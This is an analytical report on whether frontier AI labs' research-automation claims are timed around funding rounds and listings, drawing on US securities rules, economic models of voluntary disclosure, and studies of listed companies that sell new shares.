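# The timing of AI labs' research-automation claims around funding rounds

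## How AI labs raise money and what they say about automating research

In the first eight days of June 2026, two AI companies announced that they had confidentially submitted paperwork for a stock-market listing, and each also published a document about how far AI could take over the company's own research. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, announced its submission on June 1 and published *When AI builds itself*, an essay on automating AI development, on June 4. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, announced its submission on June 8 in *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026) and on the same day published *Built for broad benefit* (2026), a plan by its chief executive, Altman, and its chief scientist, Pachocki.

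Accounting researchers have long studied what companies say before they sell shares. The seller knows far more about itself than the buyers do, which economists call information asymmetry. Voluntary disclosure, meaning anything the company publishes without a legal duty to do so, may narrow that gap. It may also raise the price of the shares about to be sold, which researchers call hyping and lawyers call conditioning the market. Frontier AI labs, the companies that train the most capable models, are a difficult case because one of their most striking disclosures is very hard for outsiders to check. They state how much of their AI research AI now does or speeds up, or will by a given date. This report calls such a public statement a research-automation claim.

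Labs sell shares in private rounds, employee share sales and listings. All three count as capital raises, but they follow different schedules. According to *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO after raising $65 billion* (Fiegerman, 2026), Anthropic had just sold $65 billion of shares privately, at a valuation of $965 billion, when it submitted its draft IPO filing. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Joins a Massive AI IPO Pipeline Now Worth $3.6 Trillion* (2026) dates that round to May and OpenAI's latest, at a valuation of $852 billion, to March.

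### From first talks to announcement

A private round usually starts with the company, or a bank working for it, showing selected investors a slide presentation (the investor deck) and answering their questions. The investors form a view of what the company is worth. If the talks go well, the two sides agree on the price per share, the amount, and any rights the new shareholders get. Lawyers then draft the full contracts while the investors review the company's finances. The investors commit at signing, and the money and shares change hands at closing, sometimes weeks later and sometimes in installments. The company decides whether and when to announce the round.

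The paperwork is sometimes more standardized. Venture Capital Journal's *Private Placement Reform* describes sales in which a company or its bankers send potential investors numbered copies of a memorandum, and each buyer signs an agreement certifying that it has done its own checks and accepts the risks.

Outsiders tend to learn about funding rounds late. Companies and investors don't have to disclose their talks, and they usually promise to keep the terms confidential. Under the exemption that companies most often use, the first document they must file is a short notice called Form D. It is due within 15 days after the first sale, according to *Private Placements* (2024) from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator. Any earlier information comes from leaks. For instance, Fiegerman's article cites unnamed people familiar with the matter as saying that Anthropic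 told investors its annualized revenue would soon pass $50 billion.

Researchers who try to link labs' claims to raises choose a raise window, the days when they assume the incentive to impress investors is strongest. In a private round, that incentive presumably peaks during the talks, before the lab and investors agree on a price, but outsiders can see only the announcement date. A window that starts on announcement day could therefore miss the period of interest entirely.

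Employees can sell their shares through a tender offer, in which new investors, or sometimes the company itself, offer to buy stock from existing shareholders. The proceeds go to those shareholders, so a high price adds nothing to the company's treasury, but it may benefit staff, including those who produce and publish the research figures. Axios' *OpenAI files paperwork for an IPO* (2026) reported that OpenAI was working toward a tender offer to let investors cash out while it remained private.

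Of the ways to raise money, a stock market listing takes the longest and leaves the clearest record. The company first submits a draft prospectus on Form S-1, which it can do confidentially. The SEC then reviews the company's finances before the public can see them, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork* (2026) explains. Next, the company files publicly and sets a price range, the SEC allows the sale to go ahead, and the company sets a final price. Anthropic submitted its draft on June 1 and filed publicly on October 26, 147 days later. On November 10 it set a price range, aiming to raise around $61 billion, according to Law360's *AI Giant Anthropic Launches Plans For Estimated $61B IPO*. InsiderPrint's *Anthropic Goes Public. Now Its Safety Promise Goes on Trial* (2026) gives the final price as $83 a share and the first trade as $111.50, about a third higher.

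The company collects the offer price, so its own incentive is strongest until the shares are priced. Its shareholders' interest lasts longer. The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook* reported a plan to let existing holders sell some stock in the listing, with longer-than-usual lock-ups (the periods after a listing when insiders may not sell). Shareholders who must wait months to sell care about the share price when the lock-up ends.

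### What the law lets a company say

US law requires a company selling shares either to register the sale with the SEC or to qualify for an exemption, and each route puts different limits on what the company can say.

Private rounds use exemptions, most often Rule 506(b), which lets a company raise unlimited money from any number of accredited investors (roughly, wealthy or professional ones) and up to 35 others if it does not advertise the offering. The SEC's *General Solicitation* (2024) lists newspaper advertisements, broadcasts and unrestricted public websites among the forbidden channels, and says that regulators generally view a message that conditions the market or arouses public interest in a security as an offer. A company can comply by pitching only to investors it already knew well before the offering began. Akin Gump's *SEC Permits General Solicitation but Proposes Significant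 Impediments to its Use* (2013) describes an alternative, available since 2013, that lets a company advertise openly if it sells only to accredited investors and takes reasonable steps to verify that they are accredited.

A lab can still publish research figures in the middle of a round. The ban covers offers of securities, and whether a post amounts to an offer depends on the facts. A post about coding agents that never mentions shares would probably be hard to challenge. In practice, the rule keeps the round out of the post, so readers see the claim without being told that a sale is under way. *Notice of certain proposed unregistered offerings*, in the government's online code of regulations (eCFR), provides a safe form of notice for private sales, but only for companies that already report to the SEC and some foreign ones, so a private American lab cannot use it.

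A company that lists its shares through a registered offering goes through a quiet period, when the law restricts what it may say publicly. No statute defines the period, but it runs at least from the filing of the prospectus until the SEC declares the registration effective. Shroff, Sun and colleagues (2013), in *Voluntary Disclosure and Information Asymmetry*, report the common understanding that it begins when a company first considers an offering. Hamilton & Associates Law Group, in its guide *Loose Lips Sink Ships (and IPOs)* (2026), advises special care from the day the company engages its underwriters, the banks that will sell the shares, and says the period ends 25 days after the offering. By that count, Anthropic's quiet period ends in December 2026. If a company breaks the rules, the SEC may delay the offering, and buyers may gain the right to return their shares for a refund.

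Rule 163A is a safe harbor for most statements that a company makes more than 30 days before it files, as long as they don't mention the offering and the company takes reasonable steps to stop them circulating during those last 30 days. Hamilton & Associates Law Group notes that the 30 days are counted back from the public filing, not from a confidential draft. For Anthropic, the 30-day period therefore began around September 26. The safe harbor was still available for almost four months after Anthropic announced its draft, when it was publicly known that a listing might be coming. *When AI builds itself* appeared 144 days before the public filing.

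Closer to the filing and after it, a company can rely on Rule 169 to keep releasing the kind of factual business information it has always released, in the usual way, to audiences such as customers. The rule does not cover forward-looking information, and a company that has no record of publishing this kind of factual information cannot use it. The SEC's *Solicitations of Interest Prior to a Registered Public Offering* (2019) also allows any company to gauge the interest of large professional investors before or after filing. Those investors may hear claims that never reach the public.

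Anthropic and OpenAI both made their June announcements under Rule 135, which allows a bare notice that an offering is planned. eCFR's *Notice of proposed registered offerings* lists what the notice may include: the company's name, the type, amount and basic terms of the securities, how much existing holders will sell, the expected timing, and a brief statement of the offering's manner and purpose that does not name the underwriters. The notice must also state that it is not an offer. Anthropic's notice follows these rules closely. OpenAI added that it expected the news to leak and that some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company". Neither notice mentions automated research, which Rule 135 does not permit in such a notice. A lab that wants to announce a listing and also describe its research has to publish two documents, so OpenAI's release of two on the same day is weak evidence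 of anything by itself.

Companies may not keep strictly quiet before a listing. The Information noted that when SpaceX was preparing its own in 2026, the company's offering website linked to a video interview with its finance chief, and the rapper Nicki Minaj appeared in a rocket-launch video two days after the public filing. The rules may also loosen. In May 2026 the SEC proposed changes to registered offerings. *The SEC's Proposal on Registered Offering Reform*, by Juarez, Pinedo and Hirshberg, says these could be the most significant in over 20 years. They cannot take effect before 2027.

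### Four kinds of claim

Research-automation claims come in four kinds, which go wrong in different ways.

- Usage figures count how much AI a lab uses, or how much of its output AI produces. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged into its codebase as of May 2026.
- Estimates of speed-up compare the work with what people would have managed otherwise. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would have without AI.
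- Milestones declared reached say that a system now meets some named standard. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced on September 6 that the company had its "automated research intern".
- Dated forecasts say what will be true by a given time. Altman and Pachocki wrote that AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028.

A usage figure can be accurate and still mislead. If AI writes four-fifths of the code, research does not necessarily go five times faster, because writing code may not have been the bottleneck. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but added that this was "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real productivity gain. OpenAI's count of 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday measures how long the agents run, not how much they achieve.

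Speed-up estimates are closer to what people want to know, but they depend on how fast the same people would have done the same work without AI, which nobody observed. Anthropic said it expected the true uplift in March to be somewhat lower than its staff estimated.

Whether a lab has met a milestone depends almost entirely on how the milestone is defined, and the lab writes the definition. OpenAI defines its "intern" as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Fortune (2026) noted that the company had judged the goal met by its own metrics. In the same post, OpenAI discloses that over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. That is compatible with the definition, but a reader who saw only the word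 "intern" might have expected a more independent system.

Nobody can check Altman and Pachocki's forecast for March 2028 until 21 months after they made it, and investors who buy in the meantime will have paid by then. The wording can also change while the date stays the same. In June, they wrote that AI working with people "may" do a significant fraction of research by March 2028. In September, OpenAI spoke of creating an automated AI researcher by then, which sounds like a higher bar.

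The quiet-period rules treat these kinds of claims differently. A lab that regularly publishes usage figures may be able to keep doing so under Rule 169, even close to a listing. The rule doesn't cover forecasts, so a careful lab would make them early. A shift from forecasts to figures as a listing approaches might therefore reflect legal advice rather than a change in the lab's beliefs.

### Three questions about timing

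People who notice a bold claim near a funding round tend to conflate three questions: whether research-automation claims cluster around funding rounds, whether those claims are less accurate than others, and how much less a reader should believe a claim because of when the lab made it.

Companies can evidently talk more before selling shares without misleading anyone, so a cluster of claims around a funding round does not show whether the claims are accurate. Shroff and colleagues studied listed companies selling new shares (seasoned equity offerings) before and after a 2005 reform relaxed the rules on what companies could say before an offering. After the reform, companies issued about 36% more forecasts and 17% more press releases in the 90 days before filing, and a larger share of the news was good. If the companies had been hyping their shares, those with the most good news should have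 seen their shares do worse afterward. Shroff and colleagues found no such pattern, and signs of information asymmetry among traders fell. However, they caution that their test had limited power, and Lang and Lundholm had earlier found evidence of hyping among companies that sold shares in 1992.

Lab claims can also cluster around funding rounds for innocent reasons. A lab that has just made real progress has something to report and is in a good position to raise money. Labs also raise so often that almost any date in 2026 falls near some round, tender or filing. Their claims are also meant for audiences other than investors. OpenAI says that it publishes its figures to inform public debate and to encourage other companies to disclose theirs. Scientific American reported that Anthropic's June essay argued that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier AI development. That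 is an odd argument to make to potential investors, though a technology powerful enough to need a pause could also sound valuable to them.

Labs could be exaggerating to impress investors even if their claims did not cluster around funding rounds. A company that is always about to raise money has a reason to do this all year, and if it inflated every claim equally, the timing of the claims would not show it.

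How much to discount a claim for its timing depends on how likely the lab would have been to make it if it were false, and how much an upcoming funding round changes that likelihood. A usage figure taken straight from server logs may need almost no discount for timing, even if it is weak evidence about the pace of research. The incentive to raise money could much more easily influence a lab's claim, just before a share sale, that it has reached a milestone it defined itself.

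## What disclosure theory predicts about timing

Since around 1980, economists have built formal models of what sellers tell buyers. The models disagree about whether a coming share sale should change what a company publishes, mostly because their assumptions differ, especially about whether buyers can check a claim and whether they know that a sale is coming. Verrecchia (2001), in *Essays on Disclosure*, surveyed the field and found no central paradigm, only stylized models that each address a small part of the problem.

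### Claims that buyers can check

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) starts with the easiest case for buyers, in which a seller who knows a product's quality can stay silent or be vague but cannot lie, because anyone can check the claim afterwards for free. Grossman imagines a box that holds up to 100 apples. If the seller doesn't give a number, buyers should assume the box is empty, since a seller with three apples would gain by promising "at least three". If the seller promises at least six, buyers should assume exactly six, since a seller with seven would have promised seven. Because buyers assume the worst that fits the claim, the seller does best by telling them everything. This holds even for a monopolist who will never meet these buyers again.

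Economists call this result unravelling. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* illustrates it with students' grades. Suppose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0, and only students above 3.8 reveal theirs. Observers will assume that a silent student has a 2.9, the average of those who stay silent, so students above 2.9 do better by revealing their grades. The average of the silent then falls to 2.45, more students reveal theirs, and the process continues down to the lowest grades.

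Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data and can withhold any of them but can't misreport them. He noted that this is demanding, because the buyer must be able to verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know". He also considered a buyer who can absorb only some of the data. The salesman then reports the most favorable pieces, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst piece reported. This second case seems closer to that of a lab that tracks dozens of internal measures and publishes a few, although a lab's readers, unlike Milgrom's buyer, usually don't know how many measures there are.

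If unravelling worked perfectly for AI labs, they would publish their automation figures all the time, good or bad, and would have nothing to add before a raise. But the argument doesn't apply to claims that nobody can check. Grossman's example is a doctor who calls himself the best ulcer doctor in the world, where "best" is too vague to verify. OpenAI's "automated research intern", a milestone that the company defined for itself, is easier to check than the doctor's claim but harder to check than a claim about the apples.

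### Why companies stay silent

In 1983 Verrecchia showed that unravelling stops partway if disclosure has a fixed cost, such as the work of producing a reliable figure or the help that figure gives competitors. The company then publishes only if its news exceeds what investors would infer from silence by more than the cost. In Smith's notation, it discloses any value above a threshold T, where T minus the cost equals the average of all values below T.

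Suppose investors think a company's progress is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10. The average of the values below T is T/2, so T is twice the cost. If the cost is 3, the company publishes only when its progress is above 6. Now suppose a raise triples what each point of perceived progress is worth to the company, while publishing costs the same as before. Relative to the reward, the cost drops to 1 and the threshold to 2. The company publishes more often, and its average claim falls from 8 to 6, although every claim is true. (This requires that the cost falls outside the share price. If investors marked the shares down for it, the raise would magnify the cost as well, and the threshold wouldn't move.)

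The cost of disclosure can also change for reasons unrelated to a lab's need for money. Verrecchia's threshold rises with that cost, according to Richarson (2001) in *Discretionary Disclosure*. Zhu notes in the lecture slides *Verrecchia (1983)* that the cost may decline over time, which could explain why companies delay some news. A description of how a lab uses coding agents presumably helps competitors less once they have similar agents, so the lab might publish it then whether or not it needed money.

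Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers also withhold information that competitors couldn't use, such as a forecast of annual earnings. One answer is that investors may not know whether the manager has any news, so a manager with bad news can keep quiet and pass for one with no news. On the same scale from 0 to 10, if investors think there is a 50% chance that the company has no news, it discloses anything above about 4.1. If they think the chance is only 20%, the threshold falls to about 3.1. Investors in a funding round ask for figures, so a lab would find it harder to pretend it has none. This is another way a raise could bring out more true claims, including weaker ones.

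In Dye's model, whether labs making fast progress publish more depends on whether investors already know about the progress. If they do, they expect more from the lab whether or not it discloses anything. Smith shows that, when values follow a normal distribution, this higher average leaves the probability of disclosure unchanged.

Smith suggests using the cost model when managers clearly have the information, and Dye's when investors can't tell whether they do. A lab almost certainly knows how much of its code AI writes, so if it doesn't publish that figure, the reason is probably cost. It is much less clear that a lab has measured how much AI speeds up its research. The distinction can affect the share price. *Disclosing to informed traders* (Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith, 2021) models investors who have some information of their own. In that model, the market undervalues a silent company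 if disclosure is costly, but may overvalue it if investors think it may have no news.

In these models, companies publish good news and hide bad news. Smith notes that real managers often disclose bad news too, perhaps because they fear lawsuits or want a reputation for candor. *Voluntary Disclosures, Corporate Control, and Investment* (Kumar, Langberg and Sivaramakrishnan, 2011) offers another reason. A manager with a long-term stake in the company wants it to invest the right amount, and so reveals very good and very bad news but withholds anything in between. OpenAI's admission that people had to step in on many of its longer tasks is therefore compatible with several motives, including a wish to impress investors.

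Some claims may cluster around funding rounds because labs are responding to each other. *Industry-Wide Disclosure Dynamics* (Dye and Sridharan, 1995) describes how other banks made similar announcements after Citibank reported the level of default on its Third World loans. AI labs might do the same, and since they often raise money in the same months, their responses would fall near funding rounds. *On the Voluntary Disclosure of Redundant Information* (Kaniel, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) shows that a company may gain by announcing a project early even if it cares only about its later share price. The announcement makes the next price harder to predict, so early investors trade less on what they know. Later investors then have more reason to study the company, and with less uncertainty left, they pay more on average. This mechanism requires regular trading in the shares, so it fits a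 listed lab better than a private one.

### Claims that nobody can check

Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied cheap talk: claims that cost nothing to make and that nobody can verify. Such claims can still be informative if the speaker and the listener want similar things. In the standard example, the truth is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the speaker wants the listener to settle on a number 0.1 above it. The speaker can't credibly give an exact figure, because the listener would expect padding and subtract it, which would tempt the speaker to pad more.

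But the speaker can credibly say "low" for values below 0.3 and "high" for values above. Listeners who hear "low" estimate 0.15, and those who hear "high" estimate 0.65. If the truth is exactly 0.3, the speaker wants them to estimate 0.4, which is equally far from both, so the speaker gains nothing by switching words. If the speaker wants an estimate at least 0.25 above the truth, no message conveys any information.

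If a funding round widens the gap between what a lab wants investors to believe and what is true, the lab's claims that investors can't check should become less informative. In the extreme case, a company that wants only the highest possible share price would make whichever claim raises the price most, true or not, so investors should ignore such claims.

Kumar and colleagues let managers choose between disclosing verifiable information and sending an unverifiable message, and found that the message added no information. A manager who withholds verifiable information wants to appear to have none, and so sends the same message as a manager who has none. By this reasoning, a vague statement that AI is accelerating research would add no information if the lab could have published its logs instead.

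That is probably too harsh, because a lab that exaggerates may lose credibility with its staff, customers and regulators, and after a listing it may also face lawsuits. Companies can often exaggerate but face a penalty for it, which puts them between the apples example, where lying is impossible, and cheap talk, where lying carries no penalty.

### What changes when a company sells shares

Investors' opinion of a company matters more to it when it is selling shares. Myers and Majluf (1984) explained why in a model that *Voluntary disclosure, disclosure bias and real effects* (Beyer and Guttman, 2010) summarizes and extends. New shareholders get part of everything the company owns, so its existing owners lose if the new ones undervalue what it already has.

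Suppose a company needs $100 million for a project that will return $120 million. Its existing assets are worth either $150 million or $50 million, with equal odds, and only the manager knows which. If companies of both types sold shares, investors would value the average one, with its project, at $220 million and would ask for 100/220 of the shares, about 45%. The owners of the stronger company would keep 55% of $270 million, or about $147 million. That is less than the $150 million they have without the project, so they don't sell. Only the weaker company, whose shares were overpriced, sells, so investors learn to treat a share sale as bad news.

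If the stronger company can prove what its assets are worth, investors ask for only 37% of the shares, and the existing owners end up with $170 million. The proof is worth $20 million to them, but only because they want to sell shares. This gives a company an honest reason to publish more just before a raise.

A very profitable project can outweigh the problem. In this example, if the project returned more than about $122.5 million, the stronger company would sell shares even without proof. In Beyer and Guttman's model, too, every company raises money when the investment is profitable enough. Frontier labs plausibly belong in this group, since they need enormous amounts of outside money to train their next models. If so, investors can infer little from a lab's fundraising about whether it thinks its shares are overpriced.

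Korajczyk, Lucas and McDonald (1991) added timing to the argument. Managers know more about a company than investors do, and this gap shrinks when the company publishes news and grows again afterwards. A wide gap makes selling shares more expensive, so the company prefers to sell soon after publishing important news. Claims and raises then cluster even if nobody exaggerates and the company publishes its news on the usual schedule. A lab would fit this pattern if it trained a new model, reported how much the model helped its researchers, and then timed its talks with investors to follow the report.

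### Inflation that fools nobody

A company can have a reason to exaggerate even when investors see through it, as Stein (1989) showed in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*. In his model, managers can raise this year's earnings at the expense of later years, for instance by skimping on investments that outsiders can't see. Investors correctly guess how much the managers do this and subtract that amount from reported earnings. The managers still do it, because investors would subtract the same amount from honest earnings.

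A simplified version of Stein's argument works for research claims. Let s be a lab's true progress, say the factor by which AI speeds up its research. The lab reports r = s + b, where b is the inflation. It gains w for each unit of progress that readers believe in, and inflating costs it b²/(2k), where a higher k means that exaggeration is cheaper. Readers expect some inflation, e, and subtract it, so they believe s + b − e. The lab chooses b to maximize

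w(s + b − e) − b²/(2k).

One more unit of inflation brings in w and costs b/k. The lab inflates until these are equal, so b = kw. The readers' expectation e does not appear in this result, so the lab's best choice is the same however much readers subtract.

Suppose a lab has s = 2, meaning that AI has really doubled the speed of its research, and let k = 0.5. In ordinary times w = 1, so the lab inflates by 0.5 and reports 2.5. During a raise w = 3, so it inflates by 1.5 and reports 3.5. A reader who knows about the raise subtracts 1.5 and correctly infers 2, so the lab loses 2.25 by inflating and gains nothing. But if the lab had honestly reported 2, the same reader would have subtracted 1.5 and believed 0.5. The lab would then have lost 4.5 from the reader's lower belief, twice what it saved by not inflating.

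Readers go wrong when they don't know whether there is a raise. Someone who thinks that a secret raise has even odds expects inflation of 0.5 or 1.5 and subtracts the average, 1. If there is no raise, this reader concludes 1.5, which is too low by 0.5. If there is one, the reader concludes 2.5, which is too high by 0.5. (A reader with firm views about s could do better, because a very high report is itself a hint that the lab is raising money.)

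In this model, a lab inflates its claims to impress investors, but investors in a private round know the round is happening and can correct for the exaggeration. The claims instead mislead journalists, policymakers and researchers who don't know about the talks. Once the round is announced, these outsiders can go back and correct their estimates. A stock market listing should mislead them less, since the public usually knows about it months ahead.

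This all assumes that readers know w and k, but they can only estimate them. Beyer and Guttman's model gives a rough idea of w when a company sells new shares. If investors overvalue the company slightly, its existing owners gain the excess multiplied by the fraction of the company sold. For Anthropic's $65 billion round at a valuation of $965 billion, that is between six and seven cents per dollar of overvaluation. Persuading investors to add $10 billion to the valuation would have gained the existing owners around $650 million.

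Beyer and Guttman also find that inflation is zero for the least valuable companies, highest for those in the middle, and lower again for the most valuable, where an extra dollar of perceived value does less to reduce the share that the owners must give up. So a reader shouldn't subtract the same amount from every company's claims.

The value of k should depend on the kind of claim. A figure taken from server logs is risky to fake, so its k is low. With k = 0.1, the raise in the example increases inflation only from 0.1 to 0.3. For a milestone that the lab defines itself, k might be 1, and the same raise would increase inflation from 1 to 3. A reader who knew about the raise but wrongly assumed k = 0.5 would subtract only half of the milestone claim's inflation.

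Stein thought start-ups would feel less pressure to inflate their earnings, because investors can infer little about a company's future from its current earnings when it has no finished product. His model implies that managers inflate whichever numbers investors extrapolate from. At a frontier lab, those numbers may well include figures on automated research, if investors believe automation will determine which company wins.

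### Telling the explanations apart

Claims could cluster around funding rounds because labs publish more true information when they need money (honest informing), because they raise money when they have good news or high share prices (opportune issuing), or because they exaggerate to get a better price (hyping).

| | Honest informing | Opportune issuing | Hyping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which date adjusts | The claim's | The raise's | The claim's |
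| Claims that become more common | Detailed ones that buyers can check | None in particular | Vague ones and self-defined milestones |
| Accuracy, compared with the lab's other claims | About the same | About the same | Worse, and too optimistic |
| Once the money is in | Claims hold up, though the lab may publish less | Claims hold up, but new results may disappoint | The lab drops, weakens or redefines claims |

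The order of events can help to identify opportune issuing. If a lab decides to raise money only after it has good news, the claim can't have been a response to the raise, but outsiders rarely know when a lab made that decision. Claims whose dates the lab couldn't easily choose, such as figures it publishes every quarter, would be better evidence. If those also bunched before raises, the lab would probably be timing its raises to suit its news. If only the optional claims bunched before raises, honest informing or hyping would be more likely.

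Honest informing and hyping both make claims more frequent before a raise, but they should have opposite effects on how impressive the claims are. In the cost model, the average claim becomes less impressive because a raise leads the lab to disclose weaker news that it would otherwise have kept to itself. Hyping makes claims more impressive for the same true progress. A researcher would have to measure impressiveness separately for each kind of claim, because a lab that switched from forecasts to usage figures on its lawyers' advice would otherwise seem to have become more modest.

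Share prices are an imperfect guide to whether companies exaggerate before selling shares. A fall in price after the sale may mean that investors believed the hype. But in Stein's model every company exaggerates and investors correct for it in advance, so prices don't fall. A study that finds no fall can therefore show that buyers didn't overpay, even if the claims were inflated. Testing whether a lab's claims were accurate requires comparing them with what turned out to be true. That comparison may be hardest for the claims that matter most, because a company that wants to exaggerate will choose claims that are difficult to check.

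## Studies of listed companies selling new shares

Researchers have tested these predictions mainly on listed companies that sell new shares. These companies have a daily share price, publish quarterly accounts, and usually announce a sale before setting the price of the new shares. Researchers can therefore track the share price before investors know about the sale, when they find out, and after the company has the money.

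A company's share price typically falls by 2–3% when it announces an offering, according to research reviewed by Shroff and colleagues. Myers and Majluf's model predicts a fall even if nobody exaggerates, because investors treat the sale itself as bad news. Researchers who suspect hyping therefore look for a larger fall among companies that had been talking more.

### More disclosure before the sale

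Lang and Lundholm (2000), in *Voluntary Disclosure and Equity Offerings*, compared 41 small industrial companies that sold shares in 1992 with similar companies that did not. They collected the companies' disclosures by hand, sorted them into categories, counted them and judged how optimistic they were.

The issuers began to disclose far more six months before the offering. This increase remained after Lang and Lundholm allowed for current and future earnings, so good results alone don't explain it. The increase was greatest in the categories where companies had the most choice about what to publish. This is evidence against companies publishing as usual and timing their share sales to follow good news, but the companies could have been either informing investors honestly or hyping their shares.

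The issuers did not make more forward-looking statements, but securities law expressly discouraged such statements before an offering, so their restraint probably reflects legal advice more than a lack of motive. Lang and Lundholm suspected that companies would be tempted to issue more forecasts if the rules were removed.

The increase in disclosure tended to be largest when existing shareholders were selling some of their own shares in the offering. Those shareholders gain the full amount that buyers overpay for their shares, while owners who keep their shares gain only a fraction of that. But buyers also tend to be more suspicious when existing owners are selling, so an honest company would have more to explain.

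Lang and Lundholm then split the issuers into those that had kept their disclosure steady and those that had sharply increased it, and compared each group's share prices with those of the matched companies.

| | Steady disclosure | Sharply increased disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Before the announcement | Price rose | Price rose |
| At the announcement | Minor fall | Much larger fall |
| Afterwards | Nothing unusual | Further losses |

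Lang and Lundholm concluded that steady disclosure may have reduced information asymmetry, while sudden increases in disclosure may have been hype. If they were hype, investors partly corrected the price when they learned that the company was selling shares, and the later losses show that the correction was too small. Lang and Lundholm also considered another explanation for the later losses, according to Hemmings, Brennan and Merkl-Davies in *Explaining Communication Choices during Equity Offerings*. If publicity makes a share more desirable, investors will accept a lower return on it. That might explain somewhat weak returns in later months, but it doesn't explain why the price fell so much at the announcement.

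I would be especially wary of the later losses because the sample is so small. Suppose that 18-month share returns have a standard deviation of 50 percentage points, which is plausible for small companies. With 41 companies split into two groups, the average returns would have to differ by about 31 points to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so an effect found in a sample this small is either very large or partly due to luck.

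The journal published the paper with Wiedman's *Discussion of “Voluntary Disclosure and Equity Offerings”* (2000). Wiedman had earlier co-written *Voluntary disclosure, information asymmetry, and insider selling through secondary equity offerings* (Marquardt, Wiedman and Welker, 1998), which examines how managers' earnings forecasts relate to insiders' share sales.

In *Disclosure frequency and earnings management*, Jo and Kim (2007) followed up with a much larger sample of 1,431 offerings between 1990 and 1997. They counted roughly 103,000 press releases from the four years around the offerings but didn't analyze their content. Companies that consistently published many releases manipulated their earnings less, and their shares did better after the sale. Companies that published many more releases before the sale but soon returned to their old level manipulated their earnings more, and their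 shares did worse.

This is better evidence of intent than share prices alone, since a company that only wants to inform buyers has no reason to also inflate its accounts. But it is still a correlation across companies, and a burst of press releases can have an innocent cause, such as an acquisition, though Jo and Kim's results held up when they controlled for such events.

### What happened when the US relaxed its rules

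Companies choose how much to disclose, so those that disclose a lot before selling shares may differ from the rest in ways that also affect their share prices. Shroff and colleagues partly avoided this problem by studying the 2005 reform, which, for reasons unrelated to any one company's prospects, changed what companies were allowed to say.

They studied 792 offerings between 2003 and 2008, 454 before the reform and 338 after. They matched each issuer with a company in the same industry that had seemed about equally likely to sell shares, based on factors including size, growth, profits, cash and recent returns. Then they compared how much each company disclosed in the 90 days before the filing with how much it disclosed in the year on either side.

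Before the reform, issuers published about a quarter fewer forecasts and a tenth fewer press releases in those 90 days than they otherwise would have. The increases after the reform only brought them back to about their normal rate, so companies weren't launching unusual publicity campaigns. Researchers studying AI labs could easily make the mistake of treating a lab's return to its usual posts, after staying quiet for legal reasons, as self-promotion.

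Under the reform, companies with more than $700 million of shares held by outside investors could generally speak freely until they filed, while smaller ones had clear protection only for statements made more than 30 days before filing. The large companies disclosed more until they filed, and the small ones disclosed more until the last 30 days, then stopped doing so.

Shroff and colleagues found that information asymmetry fell in the same periods that disclosure rose. They measured it mainly by the part of the gap between buying and selling prices that dealers charge to protect themselves against better-informed traders. Before the reform, this part grew by about 15% ahead of an offering, but afterwards that increase disappeared. The share price also fell by about 0.7 percentage points less at the announcement.

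Shroff and colleagues argue that hype would not produce these results. I find this only partly convincing, because dealers' prices reflect differences in knowledge among traders, rather than between the company and its investors. If traders all believed the same exaggerated claim, they would disagree less and the gap could narrow too. The evidence from stock analysts is more persuasive. Their earnings forecasts became about 15% more accurate ahead of offerings, and an exaggeration that fooled them should have made their forecasts less accurate.

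Shroff and colleagues tested directly for hyping by examining whether good-news disclosures were linked to returns over the 18 months after the sale. They counted a disclosure as good news if the share price rose over the three days around it. The link was not significant, but three of the four estimates were weakly consistent with hyping. They also found no significant increase in the optimism of managers' forecasts relative to analysts' forecasts.

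With the same assumed standard deviation of 50 points, a comparison between two halves of the 338 offerings after the reform would reliably detect only differences of more than about 11 points. The test would therefore probably miss hyping that raised share prices by 5%. In a round the size of Anthropic's $65 billion raise, that would cost investors about $3 billion.

Shroff and colleagues chose not to check whether the companies' forecasts came true, because managers influence the results as well as the forecasts. A manager can issue an optimistic earnings forecast and then adjust the accounts to meet it, so that the forecast looks accurate. A lab could likewise meet a milestone that it defined itself, such as OpenAI's automated researcher, by settling on an easier definition.

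*Differences in the information environment prior to seasoned equity offerings* (Clinton, White and Woidtke, 2014) found that after the reform, managers' earnings forecasts before offerings became more frequent and more accurate. This is the opposite of what we would expect from simple hyping, but some of the accuracy could have come from managers adjusting earnings to match their forecasts, which limits what we can learn from the study.

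### Press coverage and the timing of news

Robertson (2020), in *Information Management and the Gun-Jumping Rules*, studied the same reform using 1,408 offerings from 2003 to 2008 and reached a less reassuring conclusion. When she counted only press releases, as earlier researchers had, she also found little sign of hyping. She then measured how widely the press picked up a company's news by dividing the number of news stories about the company by the number of its press releases, after adding one to each to avoid dividing by zero.

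After the reform, wider coverage in the 50 days before a large company's offering was associated with lower returns afterward, compared with the pattern for smaller companies. Robertson suggests that investors know to discount a press release, but find it harder to discount the same information when it reaches them through several news stories. Readers of AI news may have a similar problem, because a claim that is clearly the lab's own in its post can seem independently checked once many articles have repeated it.

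Robertson also tried to work out whether companies time their news to suit a sale or choose a sale date to suit their news. Some companies register shares in advance and then sell them whenever they like. Others sell soon after they file, so their sale date is closer to fixed. She found the effect only in the second group, which suggests that those companies were managing their news. She could not rule out that they were choosing the date, though, and nothing in her results suggests that they broke the law.

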